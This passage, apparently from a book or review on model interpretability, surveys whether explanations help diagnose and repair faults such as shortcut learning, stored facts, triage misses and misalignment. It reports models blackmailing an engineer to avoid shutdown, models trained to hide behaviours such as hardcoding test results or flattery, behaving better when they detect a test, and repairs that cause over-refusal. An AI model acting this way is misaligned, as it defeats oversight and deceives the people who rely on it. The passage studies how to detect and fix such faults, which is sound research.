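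Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, rating from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the second classifier's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some recommended it anyway. Testers rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, but mainly because those classifiers predicted the wrong breeds. People who cannot judge the predictions might rely more on the maps.

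These testers saw pictures that contained the shortcut. Developers usually don't know what the shortcut is, so they may never look at the right picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained one network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. Heat maps highlighted the tag on X-rays that had one, but gave no clear sign of the fault on X-rays without one. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for researchers who knew about it. The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for networks that did not rely on it.

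In a second study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept-based (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

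Explanations made people doubt the classifier more, but the only group to reject it knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen. A developer therefore has to suspect the tag before TCAV can confirm that the model uses it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

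### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose EvalXRL, a benchmark that would measure how much explanations help people repair agents trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers would break these agents on purpose. One agent searches a grid for treasure but gives too little weight to later rewards, so it settles for small treasures nearby. Another cools a data centre using a thermometer that reads 5°C too high.

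A coding agent, such as Claude Opus 4.8 with access to a command line, would receive the broken agent, its source code and one explanation method. It could use the method as often as it liked, changing the settings to test each new hypothesis, before submitting a repair. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{P_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where *P* is the performance of the repaired, broken or original agent, and the benchmark limits the score to between 0 and 1. Suppose the original agent earns 10 points and the broken one 4. If the coding agent uses heat maps and gets the broken agent back to 7 points, the score is 3/6, or 0.50. If it gets to 8 points without any explanation, by reading the code, that score is 0.67. The heat maps have then made the repair worse by 0.17.

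Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will do such harm for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. The earlier results they cite are mixed. In one study, explanations raised the share of non-experts who spotted a flaw in a Space Invaders agent from 57% to 90%. But in a benchmark, no explanation method helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than it did with no explanation.

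EvalXRL is still a design, and no results had appeared by early December 2026. Even good results would need careful interpretation, because a coding agent reads long tables of numbers more easily than a person does and may remember common bugs from its training. A method's score would also depend partly on the quality of its documentation.

### Putting the explanation into the loss

Explanation-guided training goes further than diagnosis, because it uses the explanation to change the weights. A person first marks a rationale, meaning the parts of each input that ought to matter. Training then minimises

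$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{exp}}\bigl(\xi(f,x,y),\tilde E\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual prediction error of the model *f* on an input *x* with the right answer *y*. The second term measures the distance between the model's explanation *ξ*, often a gradient map, and the rationale *Ẽ*. *λ* sets how much a bad explanation counts relative to a wrong answer.

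Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the modern version. People mark the irrelevant pixels, and the extra term penalises steep slopes there:

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

*A*ₙ𝒹 is 1 if pixel *d* of image *n* is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*. The method shrinks slopes in irrelevant places rather than enlarging them in relevant ones, because a network that is certain of its answer can have small slopes everywhere. It explicitly depends on explanations describing the model's behaviour faithfully. If they do, constraining them should change the behaviour too.

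They tested it on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. The network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% when it learned from digits without squares. Penalising slopes inside the squares restored the normal accuracy. This did correct the model, but the case was easy because the researchers knew exactly where every square was.

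Developers normally choose settings like *λ* by accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contains the same shortcut, so a model that keeps the shortcut scores well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend a *λ* that makes the two terms roughly equal in size. For cases where nobody can mark anything in advance, they propose training a series of networks, penalising each for relying on whatever the earlier ones relied on, and having an expert pick the network with the most sensible reasons.

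### Letting a person correct the reasons

Marking thousands of images is tedious, so later versions ask for corrections one at a time. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), the model shows a person its prediction and an explanation. If the prediction is right but the reason is wrong, the person marks the words or regions that should not have influenced it.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, compared the slope penalty with another way of using these marks, which is to create counterexamples. These are copies of the image with the marked part randomised and the label unchanged. On pictures of clothing with a misleading cue, an uncorrected network had a test accuracy of 48%. One counterexample per image raised this to 82%, and either three counterexamples per image or the slope penalty raised it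 to 85%. However, a program simulated the person and marked every wrong region perfectly.

Their best evidence comes from a network trained to detect disease in sugar beet leaves from images with many wavelengths of light. It was 99% accurate but relied partly on the gel around the leaves. Penalising explanations that highlighted the background lowered accuracy to 95% on ordinary test images. When the researchers then replaced the background with the average colour of the whole image, the uncorrected network's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing between healthy and diseased, while the corrected network reached 82%. The penalty had therefore changed which parts of the image the network used.

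The same paper is less convincing about the PASCAL VOC photographs of horses, where its network also relied on the source tag. After correction, the heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy might have fallen because the network stopped using the tag, or only because the penalty damaged the network. The heat maps cannot show which happened, because the network was trained to change them.

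### Better maps without better answers

Other experiments suggest that training can succeed for reasons unrelated to the rationale. Some methods for answering questions about pictures train the model to rely on regions that people consider relevant. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) trained two of these methods on irrelevant regions instead, and the results came within 0.3% of the originals. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that such tests were unfair, because many questions lacked the visual information needed to answer them and a common method of marking relevant objects picked out more irrelevant objects than relevant ones.

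*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reports a cleaner test on chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia patients were X-rayed from one direction, and in the test data 90% were X-rayed from the other. A network that relied on direction would therefore do worse than chance. The table gives the AUC (guessing scores 0.5) and the overlap (from 0 to 1) between integrated-gradients maps and the regions doctors had marked.

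| Training | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on slopes outside the marked region | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalty if scrambling the outside changes the activations | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The slope penalty improved the maps but left the network's diagnoses no better than guessing. The other penalty produced the best diagnoses, although its maps were the worst. On a second task, detecting enlarged hearts, both penalties improved the maps and slightly improved the diagnoses. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable link between better maps and better diagnoses in their medical data, and warn that they tested only small datasets with very strong shortcuts.

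### Three shortcuts and four objectives

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) separated these effects more systematically. They pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories onto photographs, added a shortcut, and trained networks to name the item. They used one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a kind of background that went with each item, or a colour tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures and was random in the main test.

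They used two architectures, a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs. They trained each network with one of four extra objectives. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) had combined these objectives in *VisFIS* and credited them with better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The network must name the item when it appears alone on a plain background |
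| Uncertainty | The network must give every class equal probability when the item is hidden |
| Invariance | A penalty on the share of the gradient map that lies outside the item |
| Alignment | A reward for a gradient map that matches the outline of the item |

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the human outline to make new training pictures, while invariance and alignment use it to constrain the attribution. This difference affected the results most. Training on item-only pictures raised accuracy in the main test by up to 4.8 points on average. Constraining the attribution raised the share of the attribution map inside the outline by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Dembinsky and colleagues chose *λ* by accuracy on that same test, so these modest accuracy gains are probably a little too high.

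They also measured directly what the networks relied on, by showing them the item without the shortcut and the shortcut without the item. Item-only training made the networks rely more on the item, most clearly when the shortcut was the corner square or when the background was a strong shortcut. It helped much less against the tint, which colours both the item and its surroundings. Hiding the item was the least reliable objective, and the benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all were used together. None of the objectives produced a notable gain when the training data contained no shortcut.

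The improvement in the maps also varied with the explanation method. Training had optimised gradient maps, and the improvement carried over to closely related methods such as integrated gradients. LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the picture, which all test how the network responds when something is missing, improved less. In one case, combined training against a strong corner square made the network more accurate and less reliant on the square. Its maps became more plausible but less faithful in a deletion test. Before training, they had been faithful because they highlighted the square. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that training had changed the explanation more than the behaviour.

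### How a model can keep the wrong rule

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a marker on an X-ray has a brightness *s* of 0 when absent and 1 when present, and it affects the score through

$$f(s)=3s^2-2s^3,\qquad f'(s)=6s-6s^2$$

The marker raises the score from 0 to 1, but the slope is zero at both *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, the only values in the training data. A gradient map therefore shows nothing at the marker, and the slope penalty is zero, so the penalty does not change the rule. Removing the marker from the image would reveal the rule, because the score would fall from 1 to 0.

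The invariance objective leaves a different loophole, because it penalises the share of attribution outside the item rather than the amount. If the slopes add up to 4 on the corner square and 6 on a shirt, 40% of the map lies outside the shirt. The network can lower this to 20% by making its score more sensitive to the shirt, raising the shirt's total to 16. The map then looks better, but a small change to the square still moves the score as much as before.

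Dembinsky and colleagues explain their results with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. Agreement with a human rationale may indicate good reasoning if the model was never trained to agree, but after such training it mostly indicates that the training worked. They note that constraining attributions can still help when the rationale comes from the real causes of the outcome, as when engineers use the physics of stress to show a network where a crack ends.

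Retraining on explanations can't remove a shortcut inside the marked region, even when the explanations accurately describe the model. Viviano and colleagues add that an image network can learn a pattern inside the region and then respond to the same pattern outside it.

### Changing the data instead

The alternative is to change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Each way of doing this requires different knowledge:

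| Remedy | What developers need beforehand |
|---|---|
| Delete the shortcut from every image | What the shortcut is, where it appears, and any other cue that could replace it |
| Randomise the shortcut in extra copies | What the shortcut is, and how to vary it without altering the real evidence |
| Add copies that show only the relevant region | The outline of that region, and confidence that the shortcut lies outside it |
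| Rebalance the data | The value of the shortcut for each image, and examples of every combination of shortcut and answer |

Training on image copies that show only the relevant region requires the least knowledge of the fault, since developers can outline a shirt without knowing which cue has misled the network. But it can also make the network worse. Viviano and colleagues trained a network only on X-rays with everything outside the doctors' marks scrambled. When the data contained no shortcut, its AUC for pneumonia on ordinary X-rays fell from 0.76 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

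Rebalancing breaks the statistical link between a shortcut and the label. In the heart task, about 2,494 of the 2,771 sick patients in the training data came from one hospital and 277 from the other, with the proportions reversed for healthy patients. Counting each patient in the smaller groups nine times would make the hospital useless as a predictor. Viviano and colleagues instead sampled equal numbers from both hospitals, and the AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.70 for the unbalanced data. This difference overstates the benefit, because they balanced the test data too. Rebalancing also works only for shortcuts that someone has recorded.

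Explanations can help choose the new data. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution to find the regions whose removal pushes a network towards a wrong answer, fills them in, and trains the network on the altered image with its original label. The network then has to learn other cues. With one model, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ordinary photographs and by 18 points on a collection that includes drawings and sculptures. The method needs no human annotation, but it doesn't distinguish shortcuts from real evidence, so it can hide a swan's head as well as a watermark.

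### Correcting the COVID-19 classifier

The obvious way to apply explanation-guided training to the X-ray classifier that relied on letters and shoulders would be to outline the lungs and penalise attribution elsewhere. The attribution maps would then probably highlight the lungs, which would reassure a radiologist. But the network might still use the letters in a way the maps don't show. It might also start using differences in sharpness and contrast between the image sources, which are present in the lungs too.

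Adding lung-only copies would be better because they would leave out the letters and shoulders, but they would still show the sharpness and contrast of their source. Rebalancing the original data is impossible because each source contains only one diagnosis, so there are no films of the other to give more weight. The developers would need new films of patients with and without the disease from the same hospitals, and from several regions, since networks trained on data from a single Spanish region failed elsewhere.

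Whichever remedy they chose, a new heat map would be poor evidence that it had worked, especially if training had penalised the old map. They would have to repeat the letter-swapping test and run similar tests for the shoulders and the contrast.

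## Does finding a fault inside a model make it possible to repair it?

Retraining the COVID-19 classifier on new X-rays would change the whole network to correct one fault. If developers knew which part of the network held the fault, they might be able to change only that part. Facts in language models are convenient for testing this, because anyone can check whether an edited model gives the new answer.

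### Locating a fact and overwriting it

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where the model stores this fact, using a kind of activation patching called causal tracing. They saved the model's activations on the sentence, then ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it lost the answer. They then restored the saved activations one place at a time. When they restored only neuron outputs, those in the middle layers at the last token of "Space Needle" did the most to bring back "Seattle". They concluded that these neurons retrieve facts about the subject of a sentence.

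Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one such layer as a lookup table. A vector *k* that stands for the subject goes in, and the weight matrix *W* turns it into *Wk*, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds an output *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the weights to

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

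Here *k*\* is the vector for the Space Needle. Multiplying it by the new matrix gives exactly *v*\*. Many other changes would do the same, so ROME uses *C*, which summarises the vectors the layer usually receives, to choose the one that disturbs the layer's usual outputs least. Some disturbance remains, however. If *C* is the identity matrix and every vector has length 1, a subject whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *k*\* gets 60% of the change. Meng and colleagues therefore tested each edit on paraphrases, where the answer should change, and on similar subjects, where it shouldn't. ROME did well on both, but its edits work in only one direction, so someone who asks the edited model for a landmark in Seattle may still get the Space Needle.

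In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no relation between the layers where tracing finds a fact and the layers where these edits work best, though the two should match if tracing explains why the edits work. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. Some layers were easier to edit for every fact, and once the researchers accounted for this, the tracing results barely helped to predict which edits would succeed.

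Both findings can be true. Suppose three layers add 1, 6 and 1 points to the score for "Seattle", and the model outputs the city with the highest total. Tracing will correctly identify the second layer as the main source of the answer. But an edit that makes the third layer add 10 points for "Paris" also changes the answer, because 10 is more than Seattle's total of 8. An edit can therefore work in a layer that isn't the main source, as long as it outweighs the original information before the output.

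This weakens Barez's argument that a successful edit shows the system found the right components. In the example, the edit succeeds in the wrong layer and leaves the old fact intact, so the model can still answer "Seattle" to any prompt that doesn't trigger the edit.

### Steering compared with a plain instruction

Many faults are general habits rather than single facts, and researchers have tried to change these by steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with simpler ones on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model bring a chosen concept into its answers while still writing fluently and following the user's request. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive with either. Orgad and colleagues cite the benchmark as a rare comparison of interpretability methods with those a developer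 would otherwise use.

AxBench tested whether steering could add a concept, not whether it could remove a fault, so it does not show that steering is useless for repairs. In addition, a developer can write an instruction only about a fault that someone has noticed and can describe.

Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. This may help explain why a good detector of a concept can be poor for steering. If so, a feature's effect on behaviour depends more on how the rest of the network uses it than on how well it matches a concept.

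### Four attempts to correct a triage assistant

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct more serious mistakes. They asked two small language models to point out anything that needed action in 400 messages and notes about patients. Doctors had judged 144 of these to contain a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination, and the other 256 to be harmless. Steerling-8B, the model with built-in named concepts, detected 51 of the hazards (35%). Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary open model, detected 65 (45%).

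A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The information seemed to be inside the model, so the researchers tried four ways of getting it to affect the answer. One, on Steerling-8B, was to overwrite the values of 20 concepts related to each case. Another, on Qwen, was to train a sparse autoencoder and set 20 hazard-related features to their average level in the hazards Qwen had caught.

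The other two methods have different names in the paper (activation patching and truthfulness separator vectors) but are nearly the same. Both take Qwen's average activations on the hazards it caught, subtract its average on those it missed, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. One does this at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. These are the best results for each method, with a random comparison for the concepts:

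| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Added direction, layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Added direction, layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

On these cases, the last method raised the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80, or from 45% to 56%, but it left three-quarters of the misses uncorrected.

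Concept steering did more harm than good. The version in the table switched off the hazard concepts, even though the goal was to help the model notice hazards. Switching off random concepts fixed even more cases, so both interventions probably just changed answers more or less at random. Nearly all of Steerling's concept values were already close to zero, so the model seems to have processed these cases mostly outside the named concepts.

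The zeros for the sparse autoencoder are hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. However, the method also replaced Qwen's activations with an imperfect reconstruction, which should have altered a few answers by accident. A small push in a random direction changed 14 answers. Perhaps the edit never took effect. Even if it did, the sparse autoencoder was poor. The researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens, and it activated about 1,455 features per token, which is too many for a sparse autoencoder.

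The best result has weaknesses too. Basu and colleagues calculated and tested the direction on the same hazards, so it might do worse on new patients. They also ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the strongest setting. At half that strength, a random direction fixed 3 cases and broke 9, while the calculated direction fixed 10 more cases than it broke, so the gain is probably not just noise.

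### Whether the triage model knew about the hazards

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen encodes internally and what it outputs. They subtract Qwen's 45% detection rate from the probe's AUC of 98%, but these are different measures. Over all 400 cases, the probe was right about 96% of the time and Qwen about 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the scoring. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which counted as a miss. With a better phrase list, Qwen detected 73% of the hazards, so about half of the 79 recorded misses were scoring errors. Some of the apparent fixes may therefore have changed only the wording of the answer. At least 21 hazards concerned privacy, where a sensible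 answer need not send anyone to a doctor.

The probe may also have learned to recognise the source of a case rather than danger. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and 132 of those 200 were hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients' records, and only 12 were hazards. A classifier that recognised only the source of a text would have an AUC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's AUC for each source separately.

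A calculation from the reported figures shows that the texts' source cannot fully explain the probe's performance. An AUC of 0.982 means that the probe misranked about 680 of the 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one harmless case. In 11,232 of these pairs, both texts come from the same source. Even if all the errors were in these same-source pairs, the probe ranked about 94% of them correctly.

What the probe detected within each source is less clear. Its AUC was already 0.96 at the first of Qwen's 28 layers, where the network has barely begun to process the text. Much of its success may therefore come from single words, such as "overdose", that a simple word count would also pick up. If so, Qwen's layers contained the warning signs but did not necessarily represent the patient as being in danger. Failing to act on such signs is less surprising than failing to act on a finished diagnosis.

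A probe can be useful even if nobody can use it to steer the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using it to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. Suppose 60 of 1,000 messages contain a hazard, and a probe catches 54 of them while wrongly flagging 47 harmless ones. Staff would then read 101 messages instead of 1,000. The hospital would first have to test the probe on its own messages, because a probe that had learned a single doctor's writing style would fail on them.

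### Repairs that began with an explanation

Researchers have sometimes used findings from inside a model to repair it, and tested the repairs. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool that splits the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into named components. The tool showed how much each component contributed to a prediction and let people turn that component up or down. In one task, text written on an object made CLIP misidentify the object. In the other, replacing a man in a picture with a woman made CLIP predict a lower-status job.

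All eight participants corrected both faults, usually by suppressing a component. Some did so without having identified the fault or the component responsible, so trial and error was sometimes enough. Each correction applied only to the picture on the screen, and participants warned that it might not work on other pictures and could have side effects. For example, a component that responds to women is useful in many pictures where using gender does no harm.

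Other repairs change the training data. Influence functions estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues report that Agia and colleagues (2025) used them to find harmful demonstrations in robot training data, and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. This approach traces a fault to the training data, so nobody has to locate it inside the network. Orgad and colleagues also count some 2025 methods for editing models with sparse autoencoders among the tested successes, though they say such successes are a small fraction of the research.

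### Do internal tools help investigators find a fault?

Someone has to find a hidden fault before anyone can repair it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or flattering feedback given only to Anthropic's researchers. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as investigator, questioning each version using different tools and making ten guesses about its behaviour.

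With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, such as the opening of a document for the target to continue. They raised the rate to between 52% and 58% without looking inside the target. Tools that read or changed activations helped only on the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that the researchers had trained hardest not to confess, these tools slightly lowered the average success rate.

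One reason is that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The autoencoder helped more with a model that was sceptical about regulating AI. The investigator discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs without the autoencoder and in 8 with it, though it did so in 15 with each of two prompt-writing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger investigator might make better use of internal evidence.

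Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, asked when internal tools offer anything that questioning a model doesn't. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies learned to state the real rule, others learned to state a false one, and the rest had no training in explanation. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra evidence, and predicted the other 90. This table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

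| Extra evidence | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When they were not, only gradient-based feature attribution helped, by about three to five points. Relevance patching was the best version, and it helped more with finding the facts in the rule than with working out the exact thresholds. Sparse autoencoder scores were no better than chance at showing whether a fact belonged to the rule. Zhong and colleagues found that such tools mostly detect which facts are in the model's input, not which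 ones affect its decision.

These were small models with simple rules, and an investigator of a real model would not have a list of ten facts. The newer tools failed in a setting that should have suited them, which makes the result more discouraging. But attribution helped in the case that matters most for safety, where a model's explanations of its reasoning are uninformative or false.

### Repairs without looking inside

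Developers have repaired serious faults mainly by changing the training data. When Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers first trained the model on cases much like those in the test. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it down to about 1%. A different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, did as well with one twenty-eighth of that amount.

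The two kinds of data differed more on other tests. Training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best on an older, broader assessment. Anthropic had also used the test-like cases to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In the steering experiment in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being in a test. The internal tool helped show that a perfect test score overstated how well the model behaved, but it did not repair the model.

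Kutasov and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's training rather than inside the network. They considered whether training had rewarded the bad behaviour or had failed to cover such situations. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggested that the model was playing a character from fiction. Almost all the earlier safety training had also consisted of ordinary chat, without the software tools that the test gave the model. This explanation led to several of the repairs, including new stories about AI systems that behave well.

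Even the search for a repair can now be largely automatic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Groups of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and used the score to plan its next attempt. For each benchmark, the score is

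$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b}$$

which is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that the repair closes. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over several benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of only 20%, so agents gained little by fixing just one.

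The best methods reduced all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their ideas after each result and the people could not. The results still show that developers can now try many repairs without understanding the fault in detail.

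About a quarter of the agents' 1,601 methods intervened inside the model by steering it, and this seems to have helped with flattery. Ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, while training the model to keep the answer it gives without social pressure closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%, mainly by steering a copy of the model away from flattery and training the original to imitate it. The repair then lasted after the steering stopped. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the exact contribution of steering is uncertain, but training a model to imitate a steered copy is more promising than steering the model while it serves users.

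### Verifying a repair

A repair needs testing on cases that were not used to design it, and those cases should differ in kind as well as in content. Chen and colleagues showed why by letting agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks with the same kind of attack, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, where the repaired model was worse than the original. For the triage assistant, a suitable test would be to calculate the direction from one hospital's messages and try it on another's.

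Side effects are easier to miss because they can occur anywhere. Basu and colleagues counted the hazards that the model caught before steering but missed afterwards. They did not report how many harmless messages steering turned into false alarms. Among 1,000 messages with 60 hazards, their best method would catch about six more hazards. If it also raised the false-alarm rate by five percentage points, staff would have to deal with 47 more false alarms.

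Small tests are also a problem because damage from a repair can go undetected. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions. Yet instruction-following got worse in all ten of the final models, by around ten points or more in half of them. These drops passed the check because a test of 200 questions could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Similarly, a repair that broke none of Qwen's 65 correct detections could still have a true failure rate above 5%.

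A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. When agents worked on ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion weights, their highest-scoring version scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed the check for excessive refusals scored 22, so developers who measured only harmful answers would have chosen the version that refused too much.

A repair based on an explanation has to work better than simpler ones, such as an instruction in the prompt or ordinary retraining. Basu and colleagues tested a safety reminder in the prompt on Steerling-8B but not on Qwen, so a one-sentence reminder might have helped Qwen as much as the best steering did. They didn't test retraining on either model. They had 400 labelled cases, so they could have trained Qwen on half and compared it with the steered model on the rest, counting missed hazards and false alarms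 for both.
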